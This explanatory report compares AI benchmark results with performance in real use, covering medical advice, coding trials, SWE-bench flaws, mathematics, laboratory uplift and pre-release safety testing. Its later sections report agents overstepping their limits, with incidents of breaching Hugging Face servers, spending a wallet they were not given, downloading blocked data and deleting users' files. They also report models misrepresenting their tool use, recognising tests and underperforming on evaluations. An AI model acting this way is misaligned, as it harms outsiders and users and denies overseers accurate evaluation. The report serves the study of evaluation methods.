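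One explanation is that the tool improved the notes more than the care. An officer prompted to record more detail will look better to a reviewer even if the patient receives the same treatment. The trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, which fits this. The other explanation is that care did improve, but too few patients had a bad outcome for the trial to detect the improvement. According to the medical reference service Epocrates, a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest benefit in such a setting.

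Some of the tool's good advice also had no effect because officers did not act on it. Experts reviewed 1,000 red signals and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Officers followed it fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. They were not required to follow it, but the experts thought the officers' decisions were justified in only 284 cases.

### Experienced programmers with and without AI

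Software developers can run and test what a model produces, so they might be expected to gain more from it than patients do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run between February and June 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers decided at random whether a developer could use AI on each task. When they could use AI, the developers mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

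Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it was not, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

Becker and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment that found a 56% speedup. The developers in that experiment wrote a very basic web server and could see the tests it had to pass. This task is close to a benchmark task, and similar programs are common in the text on which models train. The developers in METR's trial were modifying projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes. They also knew the projects well, so, like the experts in the skin studies, they had less to gain from help.

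The result of METR's first trial is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported results in February 2026 for 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility of a slowdown.

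METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. If AI halves the time for 40 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, the true saving is 20%. If the developer holds back half of those 40 tasks, the measured saving falls to 12.5%. As in the skin clinics, the choice of cases can change the result even when researchers measure every case correctly.

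Asking developers how much they gain would avoid this problem, but their answers may be no more reliable than those in the first trial. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff estimated AI's value lower than any other group did, perhaps because they knew how wrong earlier estimates had been. AI was probably speeding up many developers by early 2026, but none of these studies shows by how much.

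### What a pass on SWE-bench means

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of coding ability. Each of its 500 tasks gives a model a description of a real problem in an open-source project, and automated tests check whether the model's change fixes it. In practice, one of the project's maintainers would also have to accept the change.

METR (2026) reported how often project maintainers would approve code changes written by AI models. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to allow for strict or inconsistent reviewing.

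The maintainers' approval rate was 35 percentage points below the models' pass rate on the automated tests before this adjustment, and 24 points below after it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have accepted their changes on about 23%, or a third after the adjustment. Some of the rejected changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but did not fix the problem or broke something else.

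The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt at each task, whereas a human developer can revise a change after a reviewer's comments. METR expects better instructions to resolve many of the objections. It therefore treats the result as a warning about how to read the scores, not as evidence of a limit on what the models can do.

The test results also didn't reflect differences in code quality between models. Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on nearly the same number of tasks (60, 61 and 63), but METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A team that cared about clean code would have had good reason to prefer one of the Anthropic models.

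OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests accepted only one way of solving the problem, and in one case they required a function name that the task description did not mention. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

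The audit found about 82 flawed tasks out of 500. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tasks and their solutions are public, and OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could each reproduce details of some of them from memory. Because flawed tests lowered scores and memorised solutions raised them, a gain of a few points no longer showed that a model had become better at programming. Xu and colleagues found that luck could also decide close rankings on this benchmark.

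OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less memorisation. But in a later article on coding evaluations, OpenAI describes similar flaws in tests taken from open-source projects. Developers write such tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, comes closer to measuring whether a maintainer would accept a change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a first version with 150 tasks. More than 20 maintainers worked on them, for about 40 hours per task, and listed the faults that would make them reject a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a submission scores zero if it has any of these faults or if the model looked up the solution online.

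Cognition announced the second version on October 27, 2026, in *FrontierCode 2.0*. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. Maintainers might accept a much larger or smaller share of the changes the model makes in ordinary work, because everyday requests may be much easier or harder than the benchmark's tasks. The score also does not measure how much time a developer would save. Measuring that takes a trial like METR's.

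### Mathematics

In mathematics, benchmark scores rose shortly before major results. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems maintained by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version in September 2026.

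The proofs of open problems followed within weeks. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) describes OpenAI's October 6 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to many problems. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that OpenAI also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long a standard logic problem takes to solve, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and an internal Claude model found the core algorithm without human input.

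The skill carried over partly because the test resembles the work. Benchmark problems and open problems both reach the model as complete written statements, and in both cases the solution is the finished product. The work doesn't require a user to describe symptoms, as medical advice does, or a developer to judge whether code suits a project, as programming does.

Another reason is that a computer can check a proof. A program such as Lean verifies each step, so a model can make many wrong attempts without harming anyone. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

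1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A model that finds a proof in one of every hundred attempts has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300. The repeated attempts are useful because a proof checker can identify the one that works. A patient given 300 possible diagnoses would have no such checker, and a dermatologist would have to cut out all 300 lesions to check them.

FrontierMath is still an imperfect match for research. Its problems have known answers that a program can compare with the model's, whereas a mathematician working on a conjecture may not know whether it is true. Nobody could have used the benchmark to predict which conjectures models would resolve. A list of solved problems also does not give a success rate, because it leaves out how many others the models tried and failed to solve.

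In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that the real goal is understanding and that solved problems are only a proxy for it. If they are right, the benchmark was a better predictor of the number of theorems proved than of progress in mathematics.

### When a benchmark understates ability

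Benchmarks usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) a language model can write, so a low score can mean that the model reached the limit. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Most of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

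| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

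The gains in programming were small partly because the token limits were already high. On HealthBench, by contrast, the models hardly improved even with more than 600 times as many tokens. The gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems and the models differed widely. The two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones, so a test with a low token limit can make progress between generations look smaller than it is.

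Part of the improvement depends on being able to recognise the right answer. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and the researchers gave credit if any of them was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they were not. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Users will therefore get more from a large budget if they can check the answers than if they have to trust the last one.

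Token limits, instructions, tools and the chance to revise are all part of what evaluators call elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Weak elicitation lowers scores and memorised answers raise them, so benchmark scores cannot all be corrected in the same direction.

### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, propose giving a model a few long, realistic tasks and closely studying what it does. An evaluator may step in when the model meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a check that the user is human. They argue that benchmark tasks must be precise enough to score automatically, and that developers can train models on just such tasks. Real work is messier, and an expert who reads the record of a model's actions may notice shortcuts that a score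 would not show.

For their first test, the researchers asked an AI agent, a model that can use a computer by itself, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It had to write the program, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review. It succeeded but needed one avoidable intervention after it forgot where some login details were stored. It also invented a phone number for one of the forms, which a test that recorded only whether the app appeared in the store would have missed.

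One success is weak evidence of reliability. With one success in one attempt, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 2.5% to 100%. Even 20 attempts would leave considerable doubt, as with an algorithm tested on only 20 cancers. The test cost about $1,000, so 20 attempts would cost about $20,000. But 97.5% of the money went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review, and only $25 on developing the app, so repeats could be much cheaper. Other tasks offer less room for savings. An experiment in which Claude agents built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, cost about $20,000 for a single attempt.

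Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world tests are hard to repeat and cannot rank models fairly. Websites change, and a later model may find an account of the earlier attempt online. Human help also makes it harder to tell what the model achieved by itself. These problems are serious for a company choosing between two products, but they matter less to Apple, which learned from one success that it may soon receive large numbers of apps from AI agents. The researchers recommend using open-world tests alongside benchmarks, and recording every intervention and the full cost.

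### What carries over from dermatology

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that benchmarks mislead in similar ways across many fields. It collects 28 cases from education, healthcare, software and law, including the Epic sepsis model. It attributes the problem to measures that are poor substitutes for the real goal, short-term results mistaken for lasting ones, and averages that hide failures in particular groups. All three also occur in the skin studies. But benchmark results and usefulness diverged in every case the paper collects, so the cases cannot show how often that happens, and mathematics is a clear exception to the pattern.

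The advice to test on new sources applies directly to frontier models, though it is harder to follow. A hospital can ask which clinics supplied a skin algorithm's training images. Frontier models train on much of the public internet, so any published test may be in their training data, and evaluators need private tasks or tasks written after training ended. The skin algorithms rarely had the test answers in their training data and struggled mainly with unfamiliar patients and cameras. A private set of tidy programming tasks would not reveal the equivalent problem in a large, untidy project.

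The accuracy of the AI alone was a poor guide to the results when people used it in skin clinics, in Bean's experiment and in METR's trial. This finding carries over best because all of these studies compared people with and without AI. The choice of measure also matters in both dermatology and coding. PanDerm beat doctors at separating benign from malignant lesions but not at naming the diagnosis, and coding models passed tests with changes that maintainers would have rejected.

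Other parts of the skin research apply to chatbots only by analogy. A clinic can count how many of its referred lesions are melanomas and calculate how many of an algorithm's alarms will be false. Nobody has a comparable count of what people ask a chatbot, so no formula converts its benchmark score into a share of useful answers. Thresholds have a close equivalent only where a model raises alarms, as it did in Penda's clinics. NICE can follow DERM for three years, but general-purpose models change quickly. When the Kenyan trial's results appeared, almost a year had passed since Korom and colleagues listed several models stronger than the one it tested.

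## Safety evaluations of frontier models compared with behaviour in use

Safety evaluations look for things a model should never do, such as helping with a weapon, lying about finished work, or entering systems without permission. Programming and medical benchmarks instead measure how often a model does what its users want. Companies and governments rely partly on safety evaluations when they decide whether a model is ready for release.

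### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

Safety evaluations measure three different things, and each needs different evidence from use.

| Test | What it measures | Evidence needed from use |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | The most a model could do, or help somebody do | Results of people working with and without the model |
| Behaviour | How often a model acts badly in ordinary use | Failure rates in a representative sample of use |
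| Safeguards | How well protections hold against people who want harmful help | Results of determined attempts, repeated as attackers learn |

Capability tests can use small samples. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one success under favourable conditions can show what a model is able to do, and that researchers need large samples only to estimate average performance. One failure is much weaker evidence, because better instructions or a larger token limit might have produced a success. Behaviour tests need many trials, because a single lie gives almost no information about how often the model lies.

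The chance of getting past a model's safeguards depends on how many times someone tries. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, an ordinary user will almost never see one, but an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be. They give three reasons. Many benchmarks do not measure the skill they are meant to, for example because a model can find shortcuts to multiple-choice answers. Even a sound score may not predict what happens with real users. And nobody can anticipate every way people will use a general-purpose model.

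Bengio and colleagues give the example of models that researchers had trained to sound warm. These models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a conspiracy theory or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues say that tests often seem to overstate how useful a model is, but tests can understate how dangerous it is if the model performs below its ability, which researchers have observed in experiments. Their report does not estimate how large the gap between test results and behaviour in use usually is.

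### Novices in a biology laboratory

Written tests gave reason to worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous biology. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices' accuracy on written and computer-based tasks rose from about 5% to over 17% with a model's help.

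*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this advantage carried over to a real laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

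Too few people in either group finished for this result to show that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval runs from a completion rate about a quarter of the control group's to one 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had designed the trial on the assumption that models would raise completion from 18.8% to 40.4%, or 2.1 times. That ratio is inside the interval, so the trial could not rule out an effect of the size they expected.

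Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison would have been if more people had succeeded.

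As in Bean's experiment with medical advice, the participants' results did not reflect much of the model's knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices could not recognise wrong answers or did not know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models came to see them as less helpful, while those without access grew more confident that a model would have helped.

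Newer models or more skilled users might do better. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, the participants had only four hours of training in using them, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for advice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. More practice with those models might not have helped, since the participants who used them most did no better at growing cells. The trial made the work easier than it would be elsewhere by providing an equipped laboratory and simplifying some tasks.

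A safety decision may depend on the few most capable users rather than the average novice. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The trial gives them little reason to remove those safeguards, but it shows that developers cannot estimate the size of the danger from a written test.

### What OpenAI's agents did

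By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents ignored instructions or did things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its access. In another, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it.

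The payment happened during a test, as did the best-known incident, a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during pre-release testing. The medical comparison fails here because testing an agent with internet access can harm outsiders before anyone has decided to release it, whereas a test on stored images cannot injure a patient.

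OpenAI's main difficulty was therefore that its checks missed some bad behaviour during development, not that its agents behaved well in tests and badly later. In the hospital data case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, so it did not consistently flag the behaviour. OpenAI has said that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response to the Hugging Face breach. Verification bias has a similar effect in skin clinics.

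After the breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, 0% of the time. That is a large improvement, but the test was modelled on a known incident, so it is better evidence about repeats of that incident than about new kinds of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

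GPT-5.6 Sol also caused harm in ordinary use. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that the model deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent, although OpenAI had earlier warned of potential risks.

The 19 cases cannot show how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because the count is given without the number of tasks the agents performed. A company that searched its records more thoroughly would also find more incidents, so it could look less safe than one that hardly searched.

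### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to estimate failure rates before a release by replaying real conversations with the new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT users' conversations with an older model and cut each one off after a message from the user. They had the new model write the next reply, ran an automated grader to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool, and used the share of bad replies as their forecast. After the release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all, from August 2025 to March 2026.

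When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed between two models by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven of the 13, about what chance would give. With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the replays' accuracy runs from 64% to 99.8%.

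Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replay-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate than this assumption in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a warning is most useful. However, a developer cannot know in advance which rates will change that much.

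Forecasts of the actual rates were usually close but occasionally far off. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or about 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

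Williams and colleagues found that most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can make the software more realistic, but they cannot control what users will ask.

The accuracy figures could be misleading, however, because the same grader judged the forecasts and the real conversations. If it missed a kind of lie in both, the forecast would look accurate even though the predicted and observed rates were both too low. The main study also left out business customers and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides little evidence about the kind of system involved in the published incidents.

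Agents are harder to replay because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the researchers want to predict. In a separate experiment with Codex, they had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. A third model, shown a real record and an imitated one, did little better than guessing which was real.

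OpenAI later used such a simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. The comparison is useful for ranking the two models, but only a check after release can show whether the predicted rates were right.

Outsiders do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Using WildChat, the researchers picked the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI notes that people who volunteered their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects, and that AI use has changed since then.

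### When a model can tell that it is in a test

A language model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues measured signs of such recognition in GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each record came from a test or from ordinary use, and checked how often the original model's written reasoning mentioned that somebody might be testing its behaviour.

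| Source of the records | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions a behaviour test |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | almost 100% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% |

When asked, the model could recognise nearly every conventional test, mostly from obvious clues such as exam-style questions. This does not show that it thought about being tested during the test or changed its behaviour. On SWE-bench, for example, it never mentioned a behaviour test in its reasoning. Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem of recognition because they contain the same untidy requests as real use.

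Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 40% of test conversations as tests, researchers will measure a failure rate of 1.2%, which is too low but still a useful warning. If it classifies 99% of them as tests, researchers will measure 0.02%, one-hundredth of the real rate.

Newer models also show signs of recognising tests. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation company, found such signs in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length. This figure is not comparable with the 26.8% for GPT-5.2 because the tests and methods differed. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, describes more signs of test recognition, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*.

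A low figure for test awareness would not be fully reassuring either, because researchers usually look for signs of it in the model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much Astra's reasoning can reveal about possible misbehaviour. A model that wrote down less of its reasoning could appear less aware of tests even if its awareness had not changed.

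### What zero failures can show

If a model fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For 3,000 trials without a failure, the bound is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of trials.

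| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

A model that passes all 3,000 trials could still fail up to about 10,000 times in ten million uses. The real number may be far lower, or zero, but 3,000 trials are too few to show that.

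These bounds hold only if the trials resemble actual use. Suppose a model fails half the time on a kind of request that makes up 1% of real use but does not appear in the test. The model could pass all 3,000 trials and still fail 50,000 times in ten million uses, five times the supposed maximum. More trials of the same kind would tighten the bound without making it more accurate.

Replayed conversations are closer to real use, but they will usually miss very rare failures. OpenAI says its method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

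Rare failures may matter more for frontier models than for skin-cancer algorithms. A missed melanoma harms one patient, so sensitivity gives a fair idea of the total harm. A model that helped someone carry out a serious attack could do more damage than thousands of small errors, yet that failure would barely change its average score. Developers therefore also use red-teaming, in which people or automated systems deliberately search for dangerous failures.

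Red-teaming can find dangerous failures that never appear in a sample of replayed conversations, but it does not measure how often they happen. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk is not necessarily low when a red team finds nothing. The result depends on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and what access they have. Developers also need to replay conversations, which might reveal common failures that the red team never thought to look for.

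### Language as a counterpart to skin tone

A safeguard that works well on average can still fail in one language. Bengio and colleagues report that models perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, and that safeguards can also fail in those languages. If a model refused only 50% of harmful requests in a language that accounts for one in 200 of them, but 99% in all other languages, its overall refusal rate would still be 98.8%.

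Replaying real conversations would not solve this problem, because it reproduces the same imbalance. If a language makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 100,000 conversations contains only about 100 in that language. Even if the model made no mistakes in them, its failure rate in that language could be as high as 3%. As with cancers on dark skin, researchers need to collect extra cases from the smaller group and report its results separately.

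Wrong labels could also hide the gap, as they could on dark skin. An automated grader that is weak in a language may label harmful answers as harmless. Fluent speakers would have to check a sample of the grader's decisions. They should also read the prompts, because a clumsy translation might make a model refuse a request it would have answered if it had been worded naturally.

Poor performance in one language is like poor performance on dark skin when the errors are ordinary ones, such as bad medical advice, because the harm falls mainly on the affected group. The comparison does not hold for deliberate misuse, because a person who wants harmful help can choose a language in which the safeguard fails. That failure therefore puts everyone at risk, including people who do not speak the language.

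### Staged release and incident reporting

A staged release is the closest equivalent to a prospective clinical study. The developer gives a model to its own staff first, then to selected customers and finally to everyone. Each stage provides evidence from real tasks while limiting how many people a failure can harm. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra had to pass a behavioural evaluation before staff could use it. Replays with simulated tools are more like shadow mode, because the model's actions don't affect anyone.

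Early users may be unrepresentative of later ones. A company's employees are likely to give an agent more programming work and fewer personal problems than the public would, and a developer that screens its first customers will exclude many of the people most likely to misuse the model. Prospective skin studies were similarly limited when they enrolled only lesions a doctor had already found suspicious. A staged release is therefore better at revealing common failures than at testing safeguards.

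It also needs a rule for when to stop, set in advance like the threshold in the PROVE-AI study. In 2025, twelve AI companies published or updated safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as models improve. But Bengio and colleagues say there is no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable before release.

Evaluators of frontier models have less time than evaluators in medicine. NICE allowed three years to collect evidence on DERM, whereas OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks after it published the system card for GPT-6 Astra. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's release than between that model and the next, possibly because OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions. A slow study of one version may be out of date by the time it is published, so developers need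 to repeat the same measurements on each version.

Incident reporting corresponds to monitoring after deployment and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method of finding unfamiliar failures from users' responses to a model. The method should work well when an agent deletes a user's files, but less well when it tells a convincing lie, because the user may not notice.

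METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent both went beyond its task and took steps to conceal something. No agent effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case if the developers had used it, but OpenAI took months to notice several of its own incidents. The list relies mostly on public reports, so there may be worse cases that nobody has published.

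OpenAI publishes its reports voluntarily, and some safety researchers doubt that a voluntary system is enough. Under the European Union's code of practice, companies send incident reports to the authorities, not to the public. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the code's categories do not clearly cover misbehaviour that causes no security breach or measurable harm. In one such case, OpenAI agents filled a disused wiki with their own posts. Harmless incidents like this are worth collecting because they are probably more common than serious ones and could show developers what to test for next.

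The reports also need enough detail to explain what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that incident-reporting systems based on public information leave out useful records, such as an agent's reasoning or browser history. These records can contain private information, so a developer might have to share them with an investigator rather than publish them. Calculating failure rates from incident counts would also require developers to report how many tasks they checked and how, as the studies of DERM did for its proposed discharges.
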